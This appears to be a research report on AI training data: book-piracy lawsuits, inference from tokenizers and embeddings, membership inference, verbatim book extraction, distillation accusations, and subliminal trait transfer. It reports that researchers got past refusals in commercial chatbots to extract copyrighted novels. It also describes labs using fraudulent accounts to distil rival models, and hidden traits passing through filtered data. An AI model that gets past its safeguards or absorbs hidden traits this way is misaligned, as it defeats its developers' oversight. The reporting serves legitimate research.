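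The most detailed findings are about Anthropic, whose models are closed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning purchased ones were both fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He ruled that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million works, without admitting wrongdoing.

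Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, used similar sources. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Judge Vince Chhabria decided two days after Alsup's ruling, the company didn't dispute that it had downloaded LibGen and Anna's Archive through a file-sharing network. Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour on training because the 13 authors hadn't shown that Llama harmed the market for their books. He warned that his ruling didn't make such training lawful in general, and he left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them.

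The record on OpenAI is less complete. The company has acknowledged deleting two datasets of books in 2022, before it launched ChatGPT. Authors who are suing it say the books came from LibGen. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion. Her order didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Nvidia disclosed that it had trained some early models on the Pile, a public collection of text. The Pile included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and authors sued the company in March 2024. They later alleged that Nvidia employees had also contacted Anna's Archive about fast access to its collection.

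These cases involve two companies known for closed models and two that publish weights. They show that both kinds of developer have used pirated books, but not which kind does so more often, because the companies in court aren't a representative sample. Authors sue when they have evidence and the company can afford to pay.

### Why developers publish weights without data

The lawsuits also give developers a reason to keep their data private, because naming a dataset can give plaintiffs evidence. In 2023, Meta named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first Llama model, and authors cited that paper when they sued the company. Later in the month of the lawsuit, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described its corpus only as a new mix of publicly available data. Meta may have written the paper before the lawsuit, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit led to the less detailed description.

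Publishing weights exposes a company much less than publishing a searchable corpus does, although researchers can sometimes extract memorised passages from a model.

Publishing a corpus can also be a separate copyright violation, because it distributes copies of the works to others. When a developer trains on a book privately, the legal dispute is about how it obtained and used its own copy. A ruling that training is fair use wouldn't necessarily protect publishing the corpus.

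Developers can't publish some training data even if they obtained it lawfully. They may lack the right to pass it on, which is the case for part of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 corpus. The data may also be private, since conversations with a chatbot can contain medical histories, passwords or the names of third parties.

The Commission tried to compromise. Its template doesn't require developers to identify individual works, but its notice encourages them to voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a particular website.

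### Corpora built for publication

A few groups avoid much of this risk by restricting what they collect. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. To test the collection, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. These performed about as well as Llama models of the same size that Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation.

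The result shows that a developer can build a competent small model without unlicensed text, but it doesn't show that the same approach would work for a leading model. At about four bytes per token, 8 terabytes is around 2 trillion tokens, while Muse Spark and GPT-6 Astra were each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

The Swiss developers of Apertus used a less strict rule, which let them collect about 15 trillion tokens for the first version. They accepted ordinary web pages but left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They applied these opt-outs to older crawls, so a page collected in 2015 could be removed if the website's owner opted out years later. They also filtered out some personal information and trained the model to make it less likely to memorise long passages.

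Dolma, Ai2's first corpus for its OLMo models, consisted mostly of web pages from Common Crawl, many of them under copyright. Its books came from Project Gutenberg, a library of works that are mostly out of copyright. Ai2 publishes Dolma under an open licence, but that licence covers the collection and can't give users rights to the pages in it.

In these projects, the decision to publish the data probably affected the training data, most clearly by keeping out pirated books. But the groups are mostly public or non-profit organisations that care about openness and authors' rights, so they might have avoided shadow libraries even if they had planned to keep their data private.

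## What models themselves reveal about their training data

Developers rarely name the websites and books they train their models on, so researchers have looked for traces of this data in the models themselves. These traces can appear in a model's tokenizer, its weights, the probabilities it gives to a text and the passages it can repeat. Anyone can examine all four in an open-weight model. With a closed-weight model, outsiders are limited to what the developer shares, which may be only the text of the model's answers.

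### Tokenizers

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts by splitting a sample of text into bytes. In English, these are mostly single characters. The algorithm counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. It might merge "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". After tens of thousands of merges, the developer has a vocabulary and an ordered list of merges, which the tokenizer applies to new text.

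*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) uses the order of a tokenizer's merges to estimate what the text sample it was trained on contained. Each merge joins the pair of tokens that is most frequent in the sample at that point. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer, for instance, joined a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is common in code and rare in ordinary writing.

To turn this into numbers, a researcher needs the list of merges and some example text for each category of interest, such as English, Russian and code. The researcher applies the merges to the examples one at a time and counts the pairs at each step. The unknowns are the categories' shares of the developer's sample. For every merge, and for every other pair that the program could have merged instead, the shares must satisfy this condition:

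sum of (share × count of merged pair) ≥ sum of (share × count of other pair)

Both sums run over all the categories. An invented example with two categories and three pairs shows how the conditions narrow the answer. These are the counts per 1,000 bytes:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
| "i" and "n" | 20 | 10 |
| Semicolon and line break | 0 | 30 |

Let *w* be the share of English, so that code has a share of 1 − *w*. If the tokenizer merged "t" and "h" first, that pair was at least as frequent as the semicolon pair:

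30*w* + 10(1 − *w*) ≥ 30(1 − *w*), so *w* ≥ 0.4

If it merged the semicolon pair second, that pair was at least as frequent as "i" and "n":

30(1 − *w*) ≥ 20*w* + 10(1 − *w*), so *w* ≤ 0.5

Two merges are enough to place the share of English between 40% and 50%. A real tokenizer has thousands of merges and a huge number of competing pairs, so the range can become very narrow. The conditions form a linear program, which is the problem of finding the best values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The researcher's examples never match the developer's sample exactly, so some conditions will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore allowed violations and chose the shares that made the total violation smallest.

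Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five types of mainly English material (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), it was about 1.3 points, because these share much of their vocabulary. Random guessing would have been off by about 20 points. The method depends on having suitable examples. When they used Wikipedia articles to stand in for web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

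"Data Mixture Inference" also examined commercial tokenizers, though these findings are now mostly of historical interest. It estimated that the sample for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99.1% English, which fits OpenAI's description of a corpus filtered for English, but also that 15.4% of it came from books, which OpenAI hadn't listed as a source. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, the estimates were 62.6% code, 27.3% web pages and 6.8% books. The estimated share of code was similar for Anthropic's early Claude tokenizer, at 57.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic kept GPT-3.5 and Claude closed but published their tokenizers so that customers could estimate their costs. Anthropic stopped publishing its tokenizers with Claude 3.

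A developer can train its tokenizer on a very different mixture of data from the one it uses for pretraining, and Meta appears to have done so for its first Llama model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of Llama's pretraining data and that two collections of web pages made up 82%. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's training data was 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages. They suspect that Meta favoured books for the tokenizer because books use a more standard vocabulary than the web.

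Developers also reuse existing tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they are evidence about OpenAI's data and not Meta's. Comparing the two complete lists could therefore wrongly suggest that the companies trained on similar text. Only the 27,744 merges that Meta added reflect its own choices, and Hayase and colleagues estimated that these came mostly from non-English text (48.5%) and code (30.2%). Ai2 took the tokenizer for its first OLMo models from GPT-NeoX, an older open model. Google's open-weight Gemma uses part of the tokenizer of its closed Gemini models, so an estimate for one probably holds for the other.

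### Token embeddings in gpt-oss

OpenAI has used the same tokenizer for most of its models since GPT-4o. Its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens includes some odd entries, such as the names of Chinese gambling and adult websites. These phrases must have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer, but that doesn't mean OpenAI later trained its models on them. The release of gpt-oss gave outsiders a way to investigate whether it did.

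A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks these numbers slightly at every step. If a token never appears in the training data, nothing counteracts the shrinking, so its embedding should end up small. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) measured the size of every embedding in gpt-oss and found about 936 very small ones, almost all of them for reserved markers and unusual byte values. Among tokens outside the basic Latin alphabet, some of the largest embeddings belonged to phrases from adult and gambling websites.

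Finke then asked gpt-oss and the closed GPT-5 models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings and name the language. Each model got each token four times. A model receives a token as a single item, without its characters, so a correct translation suggests that the token appeared in its training data. The models consistently failed on many tokens but recognised others, including a phrase that advertises free adult videos. Claude 4 translated all of them correctly, so the phrases weren't simply too obscure to translate.

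Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained both families of models on phrases from adult websites. The phrases may have come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rather than directly from those websites. Models tended to do better on tokens that returned more GitHub search results (a rank correlation of 0.448, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Some of the GitHub pages were spam, but others were lists of phrases for content filters to block, so OpenAI's models could have learned advertisements for pornography from these lists.

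The size of an embedding is also a crude measure. One reader of Finke's analysis objected that many other factors affect this size, and that the argument about weight decay depends on training details that OpenAI may not have disclosed. The translation test avoids this objection because it relies on the models' answers, so it works on closed models too. The published weights mainly helped Finke decide which of 200,000 tokens to try. By releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made it easier to study the training data of GPT-5, whose weights it had kept private.

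### Membership inference

Tokenizers can reveal what kinds of text a developer collected, but an author usually wants to know about a particular book. Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. In the simplest version, a researcher measures how well the model predicts each token of the text. Unusually good predictions suggest that the model was trained on the text.

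Most methods for detecting whether a model trained on a text try to correct for how predictable the text is, because a model predicts clichés and boilerplate well even if it never trained on that exact page. The Zlib method does this by comparing the model's score with the size of the text after ordinary file compression, because repetitive text compresses well. Nearly all these methods need the model's token probabilities, which many hosted services withhold.

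Researchers usually report the results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen text from the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

The results on large corpora are weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether better methods improve them. The researchers used one of the strongest methods, which requires training many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it. They then compared the target model's score for the text with the scores from both groups. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters on parts of a public web corpus. When they trained the target models in the usual way, with one pass over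 an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699.

Repetition made the training data easier to identify. For one small model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset, but 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Large developers often show a model most texts only once, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each text leaves a weaker trace as corpora grow and models make fewer passes over them. Outsiders also can't use reference models to study a commercial system, because they would need to know how the developer trained it and repeat that training many times.

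The best evidence on methods that need less computation comes from a fully open model, because researchers can check whether a text was in its training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used the published corpus of Ai2's OLMo 2 to assemble one set of texts from the training data and another from outside it. They matched the sets on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and removed outside texts that shared too many 13-word sequences with the corpus. They then tried 18 methods on four sizes of OLMo 2. Zlib, one of the simplest methods, had the highest average AUC, at 0.68.

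Zlib scored only 0.59 on pretraining data but 0.78 on data from mid-training, a later stage in which developers use smaller amounts of carefully chosen material. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of text, because collections of mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else.

### False signals from dates

Some earlier studies reported much better results, but many of them used tests that were too easy. To study a model whose corpus is secret, researchers often compared older texts that were probably in the training data with texts published after training ended. A method can appear to work on such a test just by distinguishing old writing from new.

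Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious this was by building classifiers that did not use the model at all. These classifiers beat the best membership inference method on all eight published datasets they examined. One dataset contained passages from books in Books3, the pirated collection named in several lawsuits, and from books first published in 2023 or later. On that dataset, the best published method had an AUC of 0.88, while a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

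Two sets of texts can differ even when their dates are close. In another dataset, of scientific papers posted in February and March 2023, Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a submission deadline that month. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, deliberately mismatching the two sets of texts changed the AUC by up to 0.42, and none of the methods that work without labelled examples was robust to this.

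Even a perfect test would need a definition of what counts as being in the training data, because the web is full of copies and near-copies. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text from outside the corpus may overlap heavily with something in it, while a lightly edited copy in the corpus may no longer match the original. A model trained on forty reviews that quote the same page of a novel has in a sense learned from the novel, even if the novel itself was never in its corpus.

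According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), membership inference works markedly better on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones. Researchers can also test a whole collection at once, combining many weak signals into a stronger one. This reduces random error but not the error caused by comparing texts from different periods. A publisher that tests its whole archive against newer articles could therefore get a confident wrong answer.

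### Books that models can reproduce

Extraction can provide much stronger evidence than membership inference. If a model can repeat a long, distinctive passage word for word, the passage must have been in its training data in some form, because the match could not plausibly be due to chance.

A researcher gives the model the start of a passage and calculates how likely it is to continue with exactly the right words. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

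P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token 50)

The probability that a model generates a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on all the text before it. If the model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole passage is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token it falls to about 0.005, so someone would need roughly 194 tries on average to get the passage once. In ordinary writing, several words could often come next, so many tokens have probabilities far below 0.9 and the probability of the whole passage is tiny.

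In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight models. They chose half the books at random and the rest by hand, including popular titles and books by authors who had sued Meta. For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the other 50. They moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

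They could do this without generating any text, because anyone who has the weights can read the probabilities directly. They then measured how much of each book lay within at least one extracted passage. These are some of the results, with stricter thresholds than 0.1%:

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
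| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

The developers trained all three models on Books3, which includes both books. The amount a model can reproduce is therefore a poor measure of what was in its training data. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against Meta. Most of the 200 books gave similar results. On average, the model had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and could generate a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book from its first few words.

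Prompt length also affects how much text can be extracted. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A failed extraction may therefore only mean that the prompt was too short.

To check for false positives, the researchers tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training them. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. In one book, the passage most likely to be reproduced, out of about 62,000, had odds of roughly one in 10 quadrillion. The researchers also tested Phi-4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce only a few short sections of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Phi-4 had probably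 learned these from other sources.

These checks allowed Cooper and colleagues to test models whose developers hadn't said whether they used Books3. DeepSeek's first large model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 had memorised substantial parts of a few popular books, though less than Meta's models of similar size. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, the researchers could extract about 49.1% of the text from Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% from DeepSeek's model. All four developers published their weights, so release policy can't explain the difference.

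### Extraction from closed models

Closed systems make the same experiment much harder, because outsiders usually can't see the probabilities and the systems may refuse to continue a copyrighted book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, January 2026). They gave each system the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They compared the output with the original and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

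The 13 books were mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well. At least five appear in both studies: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code* and *The Great Gatsby*. These are the results for *Harry Potter*:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
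| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Ahmed and colleagues also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. All four systems failed to continue a novel published in July 2025, as expected if they were relying on memory. They also failed to continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3, which again suggests that such a failure is weak evidence that a book was not in the training data.

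The researchers used different settings for each system, so the table doesn't rank them by how much they had memorised. Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first and the researchers had to get past their safeguards. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter. Its 4% still came to about 3,200 words of the book, and may reflect its refusals more than how much it had memorised.

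These figures also aren't comparable with those for Llama. Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama with a new piece of the real book for every passage, whereas Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the book's opening. The closed systems had been post-trained, while the open models in the earlier study were base models. All four closed systems are now old, so their results can't show how much text current products would reproduce.

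Memorised books could make it legally riskier to publish weights. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a court treated a model as a copy of the books it has memorised, each download of the weights could count as distributing another copy. The developer of a closed model distributes only the model's answers. They see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly, but copyright law might do so anyway. Developers of closed models may also be liable. Ahmed and colleagues describe a German ruling against OpenAI that text memorised inside a model can itself infringe copyright. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

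### Working back from the weights

If a model's weights from before and after a round of training are both public, a researcher could try to reconstruct the training data from them. Each training step moves the weights in a direction that depends on the text, and subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the overall change. The researcher can then take a large pool of public documents, calculate how training on each would move the weights, and select a group whose combined effect comes closest to the actual change.

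This approach suits fine-tuned versions of open-weight models. BgGPT, for example, started from Google's published Gemma 2 weights, so the weights from before and after its additional training are both available. The approach is much less suited to pretraining, which starts from random weights that developers seldom publish and continues for trillions of tokens. Outsiders cannot use it on a closed model, because they have neither set of weights.

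The result also only approximates the training data. Many different documents can move the weights in similar directions, and the search can't select a document that isn't in the pool. If the developer fine-tuned a model on private medical records, the search might return public articles about the same diseases. A model trained on those articles might behave much like the original, but the researcher would learn little about whose records the developer used.

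### Shared books and shared files

Text from the same famous copyrighted books has ended up in the training data of both open-weight and closed-weight models. Researchers found substantial parts of *Harry Potter* in open models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, and at least thousands of words of it in closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The overlap between the rest of their corpora is still unknown. Ahmed and colleagues picked books that Llama had memorised, and famous books are the ones most likely to appear in any large collection of text. Finding them in eight models is weak evidence that the models also share the millions of less popular works and web pages that no model can repeat. Tokenizers can't reveal this overlap, because two developers could both use 10% books without sharing a single title. Membership inference could in principle test the less popular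 works, but it is too unreliable on pretraining data to support a claim about any one of them.

Two models that know the same book also needn't have learned it from the same file. Popular passages appear all over the web in reviews, study guides and collections of quotations. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their study had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. A model could learn those without training on the whole novel. (Similar answers from two chatbots are even weaker evidence of shared data, since there are many more ways for them to arise.)

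Recovering almost an entire book from a model is stronger evidence that the developer had a complete copy, but the copy could have come from Books3, another pirate library or a scanned paperback. Court findings about Anthropic show that one company can have both pirated and purchased books.

Researchers would need to find something that only a particular file contains to identify it, such as a scanning error or an unusual arrangement of chapters. The Books3 copy of *Harry Potter*, for example, ends with the first chapter of the second book in the series. Its copy of *1984* includes an editor's foreword. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the novel but hadn't memorised the foreword, even though Meta trained the model on Books3. One likely reason is that the novel's text appeared many times in Meta's corpus and the foreword only once or twice. The parts of a book that a model has memorised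 best may therefore be the least useful for tracing where the developer got the book.

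## Training on the outputs of other models

Two models can give similar answers because one learned from the other, even if their developers collected completely different books and web pages. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), which may be the developer's own or a rival's. Developers also collect model-written text by accident when they copy web pages.

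### From prompts to training

"Distillation" has a narrow and a broad meaning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In the narrow sense, which dates from a 2015 paper, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible next tokens. In the broad sense, which is now more common, the developer collects the teacher's written answers and trains the student to predict them.

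The narrow method teaches the student more per word. Suppose a text begins "She stuffed the pillow with", and the teacher gives "feathers" a probability of 0.7, "foam" 0.2 and "straw" 0.1. The developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity, where *q* is the student's probability for each word:

loss = −0.7 log *q*(feathers) − 0.2 log *q*(foam) − 0.1 log *q*(straw)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the developer has only a written answer containing "feathers", the loss is −log *q*(feathers), and the student learns nothing from that answer about the probabilities the teacher gave to foam and straw.

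Release policy affects how outsiders can distill a model. Many hosted services withhold token probabilities, so a company distilling a rival's closed model usually has to train on the text that model generates.

Distilling from text starts with a set of prompts, such as thousands of programming tasks. The developer sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if available. It then filters the answers, for example by running the code and discarding programs that fail. It may also remove refusals and any mention of the teacher's name. Finally, it fine-tunes the student to make the remaining answers more probable.

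The teacher can also grade the student's answers, and the developer can use the grades as rewards in further training. In a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said Chinese companies were combining several of these techniques, including generating data, cleaning it on a large scale and training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

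### Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

Meta made the open-weight Muse Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, which was closed at the time. IT-Online reprinted Meta's account of the process. In pretraining, Meta trained Glimmer to match Spark's probabilities, using "a similar data mix as the teacher". It then trained Glimmer on longer documents and more examples of agents at work, with richer reasoning. Post-training combined worked examples, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them.

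Meta's data summaries for the two models have similar wording, but its statement about the data mix is better evidence that their training data overlaps. A "mix" usually means the proportions of different kinds of text, though, so Meta may not have used exactly the same documents for both.

Meta also gave Glimmer its own safety training. According to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, this training used selected examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that penalised policy violations, and synthetic examples about handling sensitive information. If Spark and Glimmer both refuse a request, Glimmer may have learned the refusal from Spark or from this training.

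### Anthropic's accusations

Companies commonly distil their own models, but Anthropic and most other leading closed developers ban customers from using their models' answers to train competitors. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It claimed they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the labs had got access through resellers.

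Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) made further claims, this time about seven Chinese labs. The figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the labs.

| Lab | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
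| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

In February, Anthropic said it had identified the labs from IP addresses, data attached to requests and other technical signs, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors. It claimed to have traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It also said it had detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

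Anthropic's September claims include more detail about how companies used Claude's answers. Anthropic alleged that Alibaba had collected Claude's written reasoning and used it to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also alleged that Xiaomi had replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to create training data, that SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, and that Zhipu had used Claude to score training data and judge other models' answers.

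Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the account records behind them. The company also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these labs and used the February accusations to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Its records could show who sent the requests more reliably than they could show what the labs did with the answers.

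None of the three labs accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba didn't respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June, after Anthropic accused the company in a letter. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who objected that distillation is standard throughout the industry. That is true, but it doesn't address the allegation that the labs used fake accounts and broke Anthropic's terms.

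On 8 September, three US government agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies claimed that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records.

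The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a student model learned. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek in February would total 300 million tokens, or 0.003% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Alibaba's 151 million would total about 300 billion tokens, or 3%. But developers use much less data in post-training, where a few hundred million tokens of good examples could matter a great deal. Anthropic reported that distillation in its own research had significantly improved reasoning and coding with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected.

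### Open-weight teachers and text from the web

Companies, including American ones, now also train their models on the outputs of open-weight models. The American lab Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early stages of fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia points out that this was legal, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit doing the same with their outputs. Publishing a model's weights can therefore make other companies' models more like it.

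Habits can also pass through several models. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, Inkling could have picked up some of Claude's habits without Thinking Machines using Claude. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that strong open-weight teachers make it harder to tell which model a student originally learned from. He also lists Ai2's fully open Olmo 3 as using OpenThoughts, a public collection of model-written reasoning examples. Publishing the training data lets outsiders see this link.

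Developers can also train on other models' outputs unintentionally, by collecting text from the web. People post chatbots' answers on forums, publish articles that models drafted and upload model-written code. Crawlers copy these pages, usually with no label showing that a model wrote them. A developer could therefore train on ChatGPT's writing without sending ChatGPT a prompt. There was much less of this text before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so training data drawn from newer pages is likely to contain more of it.

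Accidental copying gives the developer less control than distillation does. The developer doesn't choose the prompts, can't request the teacher's reasoning and often can't tell which model wrote a page. The text is also a biased sample, because people are more likely to post answers they found useful, funny or alarming. Training on this text may teach a student model how chatbots usually sound, but it is a poor way to copy a particular model's ability to solve difficult problems.

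### What the student learns

A student model learns most directly from what the selected answers contain. Programming answers can teach it programming, along with the phrases and layout the teacher model uses most, since these appear in answers on every subject. The student doesn't pick up everything the teacher has learned. If the teacher has memorised a novel, for example, the student won't learn the text from answers that never quote it.

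Whether a student model learns to refuse dangerous requests depends heavily on which prompts the developer gives the teacher and how it filters the answers. If the developer asks only about mathematics, the answers will contain few such refusals. If it includes dangerous requests and keeps the teacher's refusals, the student can learn to refuse them too. Anthropic claimed in September that Claude's "robust safeguards" don't transfer to models distilled without its permission. The claim is clearly right for filters and account checks, which are outside the model, but too broad for refusals, which can appear in the answers used for training.

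Dangerous abilities may transfer more easily than refusals. Anthropic reported in September that distillation from a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which it says improves performance on nearly every task. The report doesn't include the experiments behind this claim, so readers can't judge the size of the effect.

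A developer can also use a teacher model's outputs to train a student model to behave differently from the teacher. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. A student could therefore program like Claude but answer questions about Chinese politics very differently.

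### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filtering may not remove every trait of the teacher. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student could acquire a preference from data that never mentioned it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student on them. Afterwards, the student was more likely to choose cats when asked about its favourite animal.

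Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally did not occur when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also gave a mathematical explanation for the case where the teacher acquires a trait through a small amount of fine-tuning. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, learning to imitate the teacher on any material tends to move the student's weights in a similar direction, which can transfer the trait.

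Nief and colleagues found the effect for more animals than the original study had, but also found that it was fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves each original table of weights, *W*₀, unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α / *r*) *BA*

*B* and *A* are two much thinner tables, and α controls the size of the addition. The rank, *r*, limits how complex the change can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

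Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 number lists and tested them with 50 questions, each asked 100 times. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared.

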